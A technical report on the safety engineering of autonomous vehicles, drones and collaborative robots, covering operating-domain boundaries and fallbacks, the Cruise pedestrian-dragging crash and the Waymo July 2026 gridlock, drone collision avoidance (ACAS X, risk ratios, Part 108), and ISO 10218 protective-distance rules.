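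The category is sensible because it is based on the hazard rather than the robot's appearance, but it does not yet specify how fast a robot may fall or how much warning people need. *Safety Engineering for Humanoid Robots in Everyday Life* (Sárosi, 2025), a review of 121 studies, found that researchers are already working on falls, but the main safety standards lag behind the technology. Until 2028, buyers will probably have to judge each manufacturer's solution separately.

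### Recognising the boundary and operating beyond it

Unlike many faults, leaving the ODD may not trigger an error signal, because every part can be working normally while the weather or the road changes. Stage 7 of SACE, the procedure that Hawkins and colleagues set out, therefore requires developers to show that the system recognises when it is leaving its ODD, stays sufficiently safe outside it, and crosses the boundary safely in both directions.

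It can be hard for a system to recognize when it is reaching the limits of the conditions it can handle. A farm robot may be able to work in rain but not in snow, and the rain may turn to sleet before it turns to snow. Systems often have to measure conditions indirectly. A car without a rain gauge might treat the fastest setting of its automatic wipers as its limit, which is acceptable if the wipers reach that setting before the rain becomes too heavy for the car to handle. Developers can also build in a margin. A drone that can fly in winds of up to 15 km/h might treat 12 km/h as its limit, to allow for gusts and slow or inaccurate readings.

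The system may also switch rapidly back and forth if the wind hovers around the limit. One remedy is to treat the system as outside its operating boundary for a minimum time after each crossing. Hawkins and colleagues want developers to examine four situations: approaching the boundary from inside, crossing it, approaching it from outside and re-entering. In each, the system might respond too early or too late, misjudge its position relative to the boundary, or keep its judgement for too short or too long a time. Tests can cover only some points on a complicated boundary, so developers may also need simulation and analysis.

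An autonomous system needs a minimum risk strategy for the time it spends outside its intended operating conditions. Sometimes it can go back. For example, an underwater vehicle that has sunk too deep can rise. But a car cannot leave a flash flood by waiting for better weather. Waymo recalled its software in 2026 after one of its cars encountered a flooded road in San Antonio, according to SlashGear's *Fourth Of July Gridlock Killed Waymo's High-Tech Self-Driving Cars*.

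A system can also hand control to a person, but the handover can itself be dangerous. A self-navigating ship might keep control in a channel too narrow for it, or give up control in a wide one when the crew is not ready. Hawkins and colleagues cite evidence that a driver may need about 35 seconds to stabilise a car's steering after taking over, far longer than the average of 2.72 seconds that drivers took to make their first move.

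SACE also requires a record of which risks each group is prepared to accept. Passengers and other road users bear the risk of a driverless car's fallback, but engineers decide whether that risk is acceptable.

### The Cruise crash of 2 October 2023

A fallback can also go wrong because the system misunderstands what has just happened. In the case that Koopman and Widen discuss, a Cruise robotaxi pulled over with a pedestrian underneath. Cruise commissioned investigations from the law firm Quinn Emanuel and the engineering consultancy Exponent, and its filing contains both. *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* (Koopman, 2024) combines them into a single timeline.

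At 9.29 pm a Cruise car with nobody on board and a Nissan with a human driver set off side by side from a traffic light in San Francisco. Moments later a pedestrian started to cross ahead of them against the signal. While she was in the Cruise car's lane, the car accelerated from 9 to 22 km/h because its software predicted that she would be gone in time. She walked on into the Nissan's lane and paused there, blocked by oncoming traffic. The Cruise software was also tracking the Nissan, and the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the pedestrian were consistent with a collision, but it checked only for conflicts with the Cruise car's own route.

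The Nissan hit her at about 35 km/h. She landed about 6.6 metres in front of the Cruise car, 0.78 seconds before it reached her. The car commanded braking only 0.25 seconds before the impact, and hit her at 30 km/h.

Exponent concluded that the collision may have been unavoidable and that a reasonable human driver would probably have hit her too. Koopman, using Exponent's own data, says that braking as soon as she entered the lane would have prevented any contact. A simple calculation supports him if the software could respond and the brakes could take full effect within 0.34 seconds, which a computer might manage but a person could not. At 0.92 g, the rate of the Volvo in the Tempe crash, the car needed 3.8 metres to stop from its speed when she entered the lane. That left 2.8 metres, which the car would cover in 0.34 seconds.

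The car's software then had to classify the collision. It used tracking data from just before the impact, but the pedestrian was so close to the car that the lidars could detect only her raised leg. The software classified the crash as a side impact. A frontal collision would have triggered an emergency stop, but the response to a side impact, which the software treated as less severe, was to pull over to the outermost lane. The car was already in that lane, but a mislabelled lane edge in its map kept the software from detecting this.

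The Cruise robotaxi stopped 1.78 seconds after the impact and started moving again 0.05 seconds later. It dragged the pedestrian about 6 metres, at up to 12 km/h, although a side camera showed her legs throughout. Her body's resistance made a wheel slip, which the car detected as a degraded state, and it stopped three seconds later. If the wheel had not slipped, the car might have continued for up to 30 metres. She survived with severe injuries, according to *Lessons from the Cruise Robotaxi Pedestrian Dragging Mishap* (2024).

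Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed to the dragging, so it was a functional insufficiency. The car's fallback worked largely as designed but was based on a wrong diagnosis. Exponent conceded that an attentive human driver would have noticed the impact and investigated before driving on.

Koopman recommends that a car wait briefly for remote staff after a collision. In this crash, remote staff connected within five seconds of the impact, but the car was already moving. Their advice could have prevented the dragging, though the car would have blocked a lane while it waited. Koopman suspects that public criticism of robotaxis for blocking streets had encouraged the choice to move. The argument for waiting after a collision is strong because moving can cause irreversible injury.

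Recovery, the last step of the fallback, also went badly. A bystander called the emergency services, and Koopman found no sign that anyone at Cruise or its contractors did. When responders arrived, they had to ask the remote staff to keep the car in place while they freed the pedestrian.

Cruise's managers spent the night trying to correct news reports that left out the Nissan. At 3.45 am an engineer told colleagues about the dragging, and more than 100 employees knew of it before the company briefed officials later that day. Cruise planned to play the full video in those briefings and let it "speak for itself". Connection problems probably disrupted the video in three of the meetings, and Cruise's staff did not point out the dragging in those meetings, but the city's transport, police and fire officials saw the full video and discussed the dragging with the company. Cruise's written reports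 to the federal regulator, NHTSA, after one day and after ten days omitted the dragging. NHTSA says the first report to describe it arrived on 3 November.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles had already suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. The company recalled 950 vehicles, its chief executive resigned, and it cut 24% of its workforce. In September 2024 NHTSA announced a $1.5 million penalty and at least two years of closer oversight. In November Cruise agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Quinn Emanuel had found that the evidence did not establish that Cruise intended to mislead regulators. That is hard to reconcile with the charge Cruise later accepted, that it gave NHTSA a false record intending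 to impede, obstruct or influence its investigation.

### The San Francisco gridlock of 4 July 2026

On 4 July 2026, Waymo's robotaxis in San Francisco had the opposite problem from the Cruise car, which moved when it should have stayed still. News Anyway reported that they were already struggling in the growing traffic before the fireworks began. After the display at the Golden Gate Bridge, crowds and unplanned road closures left many of them stuck in and around the Presidio, a large park beside the bridge.

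ABC7 San Francisco's *July 4 Waymo gridlock in SF after dozens choke streets* (2026) reported that dozens of Waymos were stranded, while SlashGear put the number at around a dozen. Some stood so long that their batteries ran out, and tow trucks had to remove them. SFist's *Passenger Films Waymo Driving Through Lit Firework, Another Empty Robotaxi Catches Fire* (2026) reported that a disabled Waymo stopped at one junction and a line of others waited behind it instead of driving around. The drivers behind slowly realised the robotaxis were not going to move and overtook them one by one. Nobody was hurt, but an empty Waymo elsewhere in the city caught fire after driving over a firework.

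Waymo blamed extreme congestion and told Gazetteer SF (*Take me Waymo, I'm home*) that its roadside team had worked quickly to clear the cars. The streets would have been crowded anyway, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay the robotaxis caused. But a single blockage can have a large effect. If ten cars a minute arrive on a road where nobody can overtake, a robotaxi that stops for 20 minutes holds up 200 of them, in a queue 1.4 kilometres long at 7 metres per car.

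A robotaxi has to distinguish a normal queue, where it should wait behind a stationary car, from a breakdown, where it should not. The flat batteries were a failure of the fourth step, because a car without power cannot move aside when asked. The larger difficulty is that one event can affect a whole fleet, as the power cut of December 2025 also did. Even if each car stops in a place that is reasonable on its own, the stopped cars may together block the road.

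A company therefore needs a fallback for the fleet as well, such as keeping cars away from an area before it fills up. Waymo temporarily withdrew its cars from San Francisco's freeways after the incidents. The mayor proposed tests to the state in which companies would have to show that they can not only clear disabled vehicles but also reroute cars during emergencies, share live data with local agencies and cope with surges in traffic and demand.

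### How much the word "minimal" promises

A "minimal risk condition" need not be the safest state available, despite its name. Koopman points out that the definition requires only a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. The definition comes from the engineering society SAE, whose J3016 classification of driving automation explicitly excludes safety from its scope.

An article from the Stanford Center for Internet and Society identifies a circularity in how J3016 distinguishes level 3 cars, which need a driver as a backup, from level 4 cars, which reach a minimal risk condition themselves. If that condition is whatever state a car can reach given its own limits, every car that manages to stop has reached it. A car that can only stop in its lane would then qualify for level 4.

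The article proposes two terms instead. The "attainable" condition is the best the car can do with its driving system as it is. The "expected" condition is what a working driving system should achieve, given the state of the road and the rest of the vehicle. If the driveshaft breaks in heavy traffic, stopping in the lane may satisfy both. If a collision with a deer destroys the sensors and the car can't detect whether the way to the shoulder is clear, stopping in the lane may satisfy the attainable condition. But it falls short of the expected one, so the driving system has still failed.

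This would keep developers from lowering the standard by building a less capable system. The main drawback, which the article acknowledges, is that somebody has to decide whether a part such as a brake actuator belongs to the driving system or to the rest of the vehicle.

The UN requirements use the term "mitigated risk condition", which at least does not imply that the risk is as low as possible. They specify when a car must reach this condition, but not how it gets there or where it stops. Under the proposed guidance, the car should be fully stopped with the parking brake on, and perhaps its hazard lights, so a robotaxi blocking a lane in the Presidio could qualify.

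The same looseness limits what regulators learn. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal to the UN drafting group in April, is about the duty to report a car's failure to reach a mitigated risk condition. It notes that the text does not require a report if the car reaches the condition but stops in an unsafe place, and that the text does not define an unsafe place. This item also does not require a report of conflicts with other road users while the car is reaching the condition. A company could therefore have no failures to report even if its cars regularly stopped in front of fire stations. To detect that, a regulator would need to know where each car stopped, how long it stayed and whom it obstructed.

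## Keeping aircraft apart without a pilot

A drone that has lost its link and is flying home still has to avoid other aircraft. Pilots do this partly by watching for traffic and steering away from it, under a rule known as "see and avoid". This method has never been very reliable. *Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Katz, Moss and colleagues, 2025) puts the rate of mid-air collisions in US general aviation, which is mostly small private aircraft, at about one in every 4 million flight hours. That is 160 times the rate for passenger and cargo jets. The limits of eyesight explain only part of the difference, because small aircraft also fly in dense traffic near airports, often without collision-warning equipment.

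### Three layers of separation

Planners provide the first layer of protection before take-off, for instance by giving eastbound flights odd altitudes and westbound flights even ones. In flight, air traffic controllers direct aircraft away from each other, or pilots stay "well clear" by eye. If both layers fail, collision avoidance acts in the last minute before an impact. A drone company can plan its routes much as an airline does, but it needs a substitute for the pilot's eyes in the other two layers. Engineers call this "detect and avoid".

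A pilot can judge what "well clear" means, but software needs numbers. Bahari Kordabad, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Intent-Aware MPC for Aircraft Detect-and-Avoid with Response Delay*, give the definition for larger drones that meet other aircraft en route. A drone has lost well clear if three conditions hold at the same time:

- The two aircraft will pass within 4,000 feet (1,219 metres) of each other horizontally if neither changes speed or direction.
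- Their heights differ by 450 feet (137 metres) or less.
- A measure of the time left, called modified tau, is 35 seconds or less.

For a distance *r* and a closing speed *c*, modified tau is (*r*² − *D*²)/*rc*, where *D* is 4,000 feet. The simpler estimate *r*/*c* can be misleadingly long when two aircraft approach each other slowly, so modified tau is designed to reach zero when they are 4,000 feet apart.

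Suppose two aircraft at the same height fly straight at each other, each at 61.7 metres per second (120 knots). Modified tau falls to 35 seconds when they are about 4.6 kilometres apart. At that point they have lost well clear, 38 seconds before they would collide. Small drones fly lower and more slowly, so a smaller buffer may be enough. AOPA's *Safe separation defined* reports that researchers who ran millions of simulations arrived at a buffer of 2,000 feet horizontally and 250 feet vertically.

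The standard alerts leave a remote pilot some time to think. A well-clear alert comes about 90 seconds before the closest approach and only suggests which headings and climb rates to avoid (Smith, Rorie and colleagues, 2023, *Helicopter Pilot Assessments of the Airborne Collision Avoidance System XR*). At about 30 seconds, the system issues a resolution advisory, a specific instruction such as "climb" or "turn left".

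*The critical impact of remote pilot modelling in evaluation of detect-and-avoid systems* (Stroeve, Villanueva-Cañizares and Dean, 2024) cites simulator trials in which remote pilots took 17 seconds on average to respond to well-clear guidance, including the time to consult air traffic control. They responded to advisories in 2.8 seconds on average, though some took more than 10.

A 17-second response fits easily into 90 seconds, but a small delivery drone has much less time. *DAA for an Autonomous Delivery Drone* (Callari, Kamon and colleagues, 2026) describes the system on Amazon's drones, which detects other aircraft at less than a kilometre. In the paper's simulations, the drone and the other aircraft were closest within 20 seconds of the first detection. A 17-second response would leave at most three seconds for an avoidance manoeuvre that takes several, so the drone has to start the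 manoeuvre itself.

### How ACAS X chooses a manoeuvre

Airliners have had equipment for the last layer since the 1990s. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) projects both aircraft along straight lines and, if they will pass too close, tells the pilots to climb or descend. It uses many if-then rules, and it is hard to predict how changing one might affect safety and the number of alerts. TCAS also produced too many needless alerts as traffic grew denser. The FAA therefore supported a successor, ACAS X, which replaces the rules with a table of numbers.

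To calculate the table, engineers first need a model of how two aircraft move. *Compressing ACAS-Xu Lookup Tables with Binary Decision Diagrams* (2026) lists the seven quantities that describe an encounter in the drone version's model for turns:

- the distance to the other aircraft
- its direction
- its heading relative to the drone's
- the drone's speed
- the other aircraft's speed
- the time until they lose vertical separation
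- the previous advisory

The system can advise a weak or strong turn to either side, or no turn. The model assigns probabilities to what happens next, because the other aircraft may manoeuvre unexpectedly and the pilot may respond late.

The engineers then assign costs. A collision costs a great deal. An advisory costs a little, and so does strengthening or reversing one, because needless alerts distract pilots and teach them to distrust the system. Suppose a collision costs 1,000 points and an advisory 10. The expected costs in two invented encounters would be:

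| Encounter | Collision risk without advisory | Collision risk with advisory | Cost without advisory | Cost with advisory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close | 5% | 1% | 50 | 10 + 10 = 20 |
| Distant | 0.5% | 0.1% | 5 | 10 + 1 = 11 |

An advisory is worth its cost in the close encounter but not in the distant one.

Real encounters last for many steps, so a computer works backwards from the moment of the possible collision. It finds the action with the lowest penalty for every situation one step earlier, uses those results to do the same for two steps earlier, and so on. It does this long before any flight and stores the penalty for every action in every situation.

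In flight, the system only has to look up the costs. Because its sensors are imprecise, it weights each cost by how likely the situation is. If the encounter has a 70% chance of being the distant one and a 30% chance of being the close one, staying silent costs 0.7 × 5 + 0.3 × 50 = 18.5 points, and an advisory costs 0.7 × 11 + 0.3 × 20 = 13.7. The system issues the advisory even though silence has the lower cost in the more likely encounter.

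Some of the table's advice is surprising. If the other aircraft is at nearly the same height but some way off, the best action can be to wait, because it may still pass well above or below. In the last moments, when neither a climb nor a descent could prevent the collision, the table recommends no manoeuvre.

The tables are also large. If six of the seven quantities had ten possible values each and the seventh, the previous advisory, had five, there would be 5 million situations and, with five possible actions in each, 25 million table entries. The actual tables for larger drones take up 5 gigabytes, even though the designers calculated turns and climbs separately to keep the problem manageable.

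Two aircraft that both carry the collision avoidance system TCAS must avoid manoeuvring into each other. The one with the lower transponder address chooses its manoeuvre first and sends the other a restriction, such as "do not climb". This works only if both crews follow their advisories. In 2002 two aircraft collided over Überlingen in Germany after the pilots of one followed a controller's instruction that contradicted their TCAS advisory.

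### Which versions act without a pilot

The ACAS X logic selects an advisory, which a person or an autopilot then has to carry out. In most airliners the pilots do this. *Airborne Collision Avoidance System (ACAS)* notes one exception, an Airbus function that lets the autopilot respond to TCAS. *SPR for automatic responses to ACAS RAs*, from the European air traffic research programme SESAR, justifies such a link on the grounds that pilots often don't respond in exactly the way TCAS was designed for. ACAS Xa, which is to replace TCAS, issues the same kinds of vertical advisory.

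ACAS Xu, for larger drones, allows the aircraft to respond automatically to a collision advisory, and the remote pilot can override that response. The earlier well-clear alerts are always designed for a person to respond to. ACAS sXu is for small drones, where a person has the least time to respond.

ACAS Xr is for helicopters and air taxis, with or without a pilot on board. Smith and colleagues tested it in a simulator with 12 helicopter pilots. In one condition, additional software carried out each advisory within a second, and in another the pilots flew the manoeuvre by hand. There were no near collisions, and automation made no measurable difference to performance. However, the pilots knew the advisory was coming, because the researchers had told them to ignore the earlier alerts and wait for it. Pilots on an ordinary flight would probably respond more slowly.

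Bahari Kordabad and colleagues simulated pairs of aircraft on exact collision courses, both with ACAS Xu and imperfect sensors. The aircraft lost well clear in 13.5% of runs when they responded automatically after one second, 14.75% when a quick remote pilot responded after four seconds, and 38% when a slow pilot took 12 seconds. The simulations covered only a few artificial encounters, so the percentages are a poor guide to real traffic. But the results suggest that automation helps mainly by ruling out slow responses, since a quick pilot did almost as well.

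Two drones can get stuck even when they respond promptly to alerts. In some of the simulations by Stroeve and colleagues, two drones with ACAS Xu repeatedly turned away from each other, turned back towards their routes and triggered another alert, so they never passed each other. ACAS Xu uses the other aircraft's position and motion, but not where it is going.

### The risk ratio

The usual measure of a collision-avoidance system is its risk ratio, which is the number of near mid-air collisions with the system divided by the number without it, in the same set of encounters. A near mid-air collision means two aircraft come within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically. Probably fewer than one in ten of these would be an actual collision.

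Suppose 1,000 simulated encounters would include 200 near collisions if neither aircraft reacted. The system prevents 190 of these, leaving 10, but its manoeuvres cause 4 more in encounters that would have been harmless. The risk ratio is (10 + 4) ÷ 200 = 0.07. A system that manoeuvred at random would cause many more new near collisions, and its ratio could exceed 1.

Katz and colleagues report that TCAS reduces collision risk about 8-fold (a risk ratio of about 0.13) if one aircraft has it, and about 62-fold (about 0.016) if both have it and respond. Most of the benefit of equipping both aircraft depends on the crews following the advisories.

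Callari and colleagues used a stricter event for Amazon's MK30 delivery drone. They counted a collision when an aircraft entered a cylinder around the drone 7 metres in radius and 7 metres high, or a 17.5-metre sphere for a hot-air balloon. Without avoidance, 980 of 10,000 simulated encounters ended in a collision. With the better of two avoidance methods, 34 did, including 9 caused by the avoidance manoeuvre itself. The risk ratio was 34/980, or 3.47%.

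The weaker method steered directly away from the point where the other aircraft would probably pass, and its ratio was 8.27%. That point is uncertain because a camera measures direction well but distance poorly. The better method works out the plane in which the errors are likely to lie and steers at right angles to it, which usually means climbing or descending.

The 3.47% depends heavily on the mix of aircraft. Balloons accounted for 566 of the 980 collisions without avoidance and one of the 34 with it, because they are slow and easy to avoid. Without them, the ratio rises to 33 ÷ 414, or about 8%. Callari and colleagues did not weight the encounters by how common each type of aircraft is, and they recommend using the separate ratios: 6.8% for helicopters, 8.1% for ultralights and 10.2% for fixed-wing aircraft. The result also depends on how much vertical space the drone has. When they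 halved it from 30 metres to 15, the method that had done better did worse, with a ratio of 12.7% against 8.8% for the other.

All these figures come from simulations, because measuring a ratio in flight would mean deliberately flying hundreds of near collisions. Flight tests check whether the simulations are realistic. The developers of ACAS Xa flew 279 scripted encounters for this purpose, then spent nine months testing the system across the United States, which showed that some alerts and tracking methods needed adjustment. ASSURE's *Detect and Avoid Risk Ratio Validation* (2025) describes FAA-funded flights that tested how well pilots see other aircraft, for comparison with the human eye.

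A low risk ratio does not guarantee few collisions. If a drone meets another aircraft on a near-collision course once in 100,000 flight hours, a risk ratio of 0.05 reduces this to one near collision in 2 million hours. In airspace with ten times as many such encounters, the same equipment leaves one in 200,000 hours. Regulators therefore have to consider where a drone flies as well as how good its equipment is.

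### Flying beyond visual range in Europe and the United States

European regulators use the Specific Operations Risk Assessment (SORA), a method developed by JARUS, to decide what a drone operator must do and prove. An operator who wants to fly beyond visual range first determines two classes. The ground-risk class rises with the drone's size and speed and with the number of people below. The air-risk class runs from a to d and rises with the chance of meeting a crewed aircraft. Together they give one of six assurance levels, which set how demanding the requirements are. A drone in ground-risk class 3, for example, needs level II in air-risk class b but level IV in class c.

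The operator can lower the air risk by flying where or when there is less air traffic. Detect and avoid has to deal with the risk that remains. *Anexo D Evaluacion del riesgo de colision de mitigaciones tacticas* (2024), the SORA annex on tactical mitigations, describes such measures as covering the gap between the remaining risk and the safety objective for the airspace. Within visual range, a pilot or observer can watch for other aircraft. Beyond visual range, a machine has to do this or help with it.

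Most commercial drones in the United States fly under rules known as Part 107, and CSIS's *Beyond Line of Sight* explains that they need individual waivers to go beyond visual range. Part 108 would replace these waivers with standing rules for routine flights. The FAA published its proposal in August 2025, but AVweb's *FAA Approaches December Deadline for Part 108 Rule* reported in early December 2026 that the final version had been under government review since 10 July. The legal deadline is 7 December. The final rule will probably resemble the proposal, since a senior transport official quoted in FedScoop's *DOT pushes back on drone industry calls for speedy rules* said that the public version was "very much what's coming".

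The proposal would require drones to stay at or below 400 feet and take off from approved sites with controlled access, according to Inside Unmanned Systems' *New BVLOS Rule Proposes Comprehensive Pathway for Routine Operations*. The most disputed part concerns right of way. Crowell & Moring's *FAA Invites Fresh Input On Expansive Drone Rule* (2026) explains that drones would generally have priority over crewed aircraft, but would have to give way to those broadcasting their position, those taking off or landing at an airport or heliport, those in the controlled airspace around busier airports, and those over the most densely populated areas.

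AVweb's *FAA Reopens Part 108 Comment Period on BVLOS Rule* reported that more than half of the original comments addressed these provisions. The rule would encourage pilots to carry a transmitter, which makes their aircraft much easier for a drone to detect. The objection is understandable because a pilot without one would have to give way to a small drone that is very hard to see. In practice, the drone would still need to avoid the pilot.

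The proposal does not appear to set a fixed limit on how many drones one person may oversee. As with Waymo's cars in the San Francisco power cut, the practical limit depends on how many drones might need help at once, for example in a sudden storm.

### Two drones and a crane

On 1 October 2025, two of Amazon's MK30 drones hit the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona, nine minutes apart. NTSB Reports (2025), an independent database of US accident records, reproduces the investigators' factual report. Amazon's ground crews scanned the surroundings for obstacles twice a day, in the morning and around midday. They found none at about 6.58 that morning. Between 7.30 and 8.00, workers put up the mobile crane about two kilometres from the delivery centre. It was about 197 feet high when the drones hit it, and their planned route was at about 200 feet.

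The first drone hit the crane at 9.49. The crane's operator stopped work to investigate. At 9.56 the second drone left the delivery centre, and two minutes later it also hit the crane, which was stationary. A battery caught fire, but nobody was hurt.

The factual report gives no probable cause, but the timeline suggests two weaknesses. Scans several hours apart cannot detect a crane that goes up between them. Also, about seven minutes passed between the first collision and the second drone's departure. That was enough time to keep the second drone on the ground, without anyone having to react quickly, if the company had set a rule beforehand that automatically closed the route when contact with the first was lost.

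Better avoidance of aircraft might not have helped. ASTM (2025) sets performance thresholds for detect-and-avoid systems on smaller drones. It covers encounters with crewed aircraft but excludes terrain and obstacles, so a drone that fully meets the standard could still fly into a crane.

The technical cause of an earlier Amazon crash is better established. In December 2024 two drones on a test flight in Oregon shut down their motors more than 200 feet up because faulty lidar readings indicated that they had landed. According to Unmanned Airspace's *Amazon responds to media as NTSB releases findings from Oregon drone crashes*, a software change had made the sensors more sensitive, and Amazon had removed the switches that confirmed a landing by physical contact. That article also cites rain as a cause, but FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas* notes that the NTSB's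 final report recorded no rain in the area that day. Without the switches, the drones relied on one kind of sensor to determine when to stop their motors, much as MCAS on the 737 MAX relied on one angle-of-attack sensor.

### Passengers on board and people on the ground

China was the first country to certify a passenger aircraft that flies without a pilot on board. Its regulator approved the design of EHang's EH216-S, a two-seat electric aircraft, in October 2023, and in March 2025 it gave two companies permission to operate it commercially. Staff at a ground control centre monitor the flights. This permission goes further than allowing test flights, but approval for short trips on set routes is much less demanding than approval to mix freely with other traffic.

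In the United States, Part 108 would not allow the same, because drones flying under it may not carry people, as DLA Piper's *FAA proposes comprehensive BVLOS UAS regulatory framework* (2025) notes. Developers of pilotless air taxis need a separate approval. Reliable Robotics has tested a detect and avoid system based on ACAS X in a Cessna Caravan, a single-engine utility aircraft. The system combines radar with other sensors and helps a remote pilot avoid traffic, including aircraft that do not broadcast their position.

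Under current standards for larger drones, people make the decisions when there is time. The remote pilot decides how to stay well clear of other aircraft and normally asks air traffic control before leaving the planned route. An autopilot can follow a collision advisory immediately, without that approval. The drone then needs the controller's permission to return to its course.

The remote pilot's power to override the autopilot is harder to justify. It could help if the system has picked up a false target, but in the last 30 seconds a person on the ground rarely has better information than the aircraft. In the simulator trials that Stroeve and colleagues cite, remote pilots followed 94% of first instructions to turn. By the fourth update they followed fewer than half, apparently because the instructions kept changing. An override lets the remote pilot abandon an automatic manoeuvre halfway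 through for the same reason.

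## Robots beside workers: keeping distance and limiting force

Detect-and-avoid equipment keeps aircraft hundreds of metres apart, but a cobot and a worker may share a workbench, where they are about a metre apart at most and some tasks involve physical contact.

### What changes without the cage

A cage simplifies safety because a switch on the door stops the robot whenever somebody opens it. The control system needs no information about where people are or how hard the arm would hit them. Without a cage, the two main options are to make the robot slow down or stop before anyone reaches it, or to allow contact and limit how much it hurts.

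ISO 10218, the international safety standard for industrial robots, covers both options. Part 1 is for robot manufacturers, and Part 2 is for integrators, the companies that fit a robot with a tool, program it and install it. *Evolution of Safety Requirements in Industrial Robotics* (Hartmann, Hamříková and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2011 and 2025 editions and finds that the older one listed methods of collaboration but gave no details. ISO supplied these details in 2016 in a separate technical specification, ISO/TS 15066, and moved most of it into the 2025 edition. The formula for the protective distance is now in a binding annex. The contact limits are in a non-binding annex, but the main text refers to them, and integrators must now measure contact forces and pressures.

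In the new edition, ISO (2025) avoids the term "collaborative robot" and explains that only an application can be collaborative, which includes the tool, the workpiece and the program as well as the arm. A light, slow arm with rounded edges may be harmless while it carries a sponge, but it can cut somebody at the same speed and force if it carries a knife. In Part 2, ISO (2025) contrasts a small hot metal bolt with a large box of paper tissues. The wording matters because buyers may assume that a "collaborative robot" is safe by design, a belief that Zanella, Califano and Stramigioli (2026), in *Physical Human-Robot Interaction*, call a concrete risk.

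A robot application without a fence still needs safeguards. In *Warning! Explicit Content*, Nelson Shea (2025) mentions laser scanners, light curtains and the robot's own safety functions. Nelson Shea led the introduction of ISO/TS 15066 and works for the cobot maker Universal Robots. The standard covers only workplaces that exclude or restrict the public, where the people near the robot are working adults, so it does not apply to a robot that hands coffee to customers.

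### Two classes of robot

The 2011 edition set the same general requirement for the safety functions of every industrial robot, however small. The 2025 edition creates a lighter category. According to Ferraro, Freda and Pera (2025), in *New standards for industrial robots*, a robot belongs to Class I only if it meets three conditions:

- Its moving parts weigh 10 kilograms or less.
- Its tool cannot move faster than 250 millimetres per second.
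- It cannot press with more than 50 newtons, roughly the weight of a 5-kilogram bag.

The Class I limits apply to what the robot is physically able to do, so a stronger robot is in Class II even if software keeps it below them. Most industrial robots are in Class II. The safety functions of a Class I robot need only reach performance level b on the scale from a to e, while Class II normally requires level d.

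The force limit of 50 newtons comes from research on pain. Ferraro and colleagues explain that it is below the force at which pain began at any part of the body in the study behind the standard. Spread over 0.5 square centimetres, it produces a pressure of 100 newtons per square centimetre, which is also below every pain limit. If the robot holds a knife whose edge touches the skin over 0.01 square centimetres, the same force produces 5,000 newtons per square centimetre, so the application is dangerous even though the robot is still in Class I.

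The lower performance level can also cause problems when an integrator adds a tool. If one protective stop must halt both a Class I arm at level b and a gripper at level c, and the integrator does not know their failure rates, the combined function reaches only level b. Ferraro and colleagues suggest adding an independent safety function outside the robot or improving the robot's own circuits. The cheaper robot could therefore require more engineering work for a risky task.

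IBF Solutions' *The new standards for industrial robots* lists some of the default levels for complete applications. A protective stop, which a sensor can trigger, needs level d, while an emergency stop, which a person has to press, needs only level c. This ranking makes sense if people usually press the button too late. Level d is still one step below the level that ISO 13849's general method gave for the fast arm in the earlier example. The robot standard takes precedence where the two differ, but a designer can depart from the default after a fuller risk assessment.

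Since 7 September 2026, machines that comply with both parts have been presumed to meet the EU safety requirements that the standard covers.

### Keeping a protective distance

In speed and separation monitoring, a sensor tracks how close people are, and the robot slows or stops so that it is at rest before anyone can reach it. The robot has to begin stopping when the gap shrinks to the protective distance:

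*S* = *h*(*T* + *B*) + *rT* + *D* + *A*

Here *h* is the person's speed and *r* is the robot's speed. *T* is the reaction time of the sensor and controller, *B* is the time the robot needs to stop once it starts braking, and *D* is the distance it covers while braking. *A* combines an allowance for intrusion, because a hand may reach some way into the monitored area before the sensor detects it, with an allowance for errors in measuring where the person and the robot are.

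Suppose a person walks towards the robot at 1.6 metres per second while the robot moves towards them at 1 metre per second. The system reacts in 0.1 seconds, and the robot then takes 0.3 seconds and 0.15 metres to stop. The allowances total 0.2 metres.

- The person walks 1.6 × 0.4 = 0.64 metres before the robot is at rest.
- The robot moves 1 × 0.1 = 0.10 metres before it brakes.
- Braking takes another 0.15 metres.
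- The allowances add 0.20 metres.

The protective distance is therefore 1.09 metres. The person's walking accounts for more than half of it, so even a robot with excellent brakes needs a protective distance.

| Change to one assumption | Protective distance |
|---|---|
| None | 1.09 m |
| System reacts in 0.2 s instead of 0.1 | 1.35 m |
| System reacts in 0.3 s instead of 0.1 | 1.61 m |
| Robot moves at 0.5 m/s and brakes at the same rate | 0.69 m |
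| Robot moves at 0.25 m/s and brakes at the same rate | 0.51 m |
| Person runs at 3 m/s | 1.65 m |

Every extra tenth of a second the sensor takes to react adds 26 centimetres to the distance needed between the person and the robot, because both keep moving in that time. If a walkway passes 1.5 metres from the robot, a system that reacts in 0.1 seconds lets the robot work at full speed while people go by, but one that takes 0.3 seconds stops it for every passer-by. The company then has to move the walkway, slow the robot or accept the interruptions.

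The robot can work closer to people if it slows down in stages. At 0.5 metres per second, it can keep working while a person is 0.7 metres away, although each movement takes twice as long.

The formula protects only people who behave as it assumes. The robot in the example starts to react when a person is 1.09 metres away. If somebody runs towards it at 3 metres per second, they will collide while the arm is still moving at almost 0.4 metres per second, even if the position measurements are perfect. Most of the force of that collision would come from the runner. Zanella and colleagues ask what a stationary robot could do to remain "safe" when a person runs into it. Padding the robot and keeping people from running may be the only useful measures.

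Another weakness is that the usual calculation treats the person's speed as constant. Parma, Tonola and colleagues (2026), in *Embedding ISO 10218 Safety Compliance in Robots via Control Barrier Functions*, argue that this makes the predicted distance inaccurate and causes the robot to stop unnecessarily. In the example, someone walking at 1.6 metres per second who slows steadily to a halt over the 0.4 seconds covers 0.32 metres, but the calculation predicts 0.64. Someone who starts from standing and reaches walking speed in the same time also covers 0.32 metres, but a calculation from their current speed predicts none. Always assuming walking speed protects the second person but makes the robot stop needlessly for the first.

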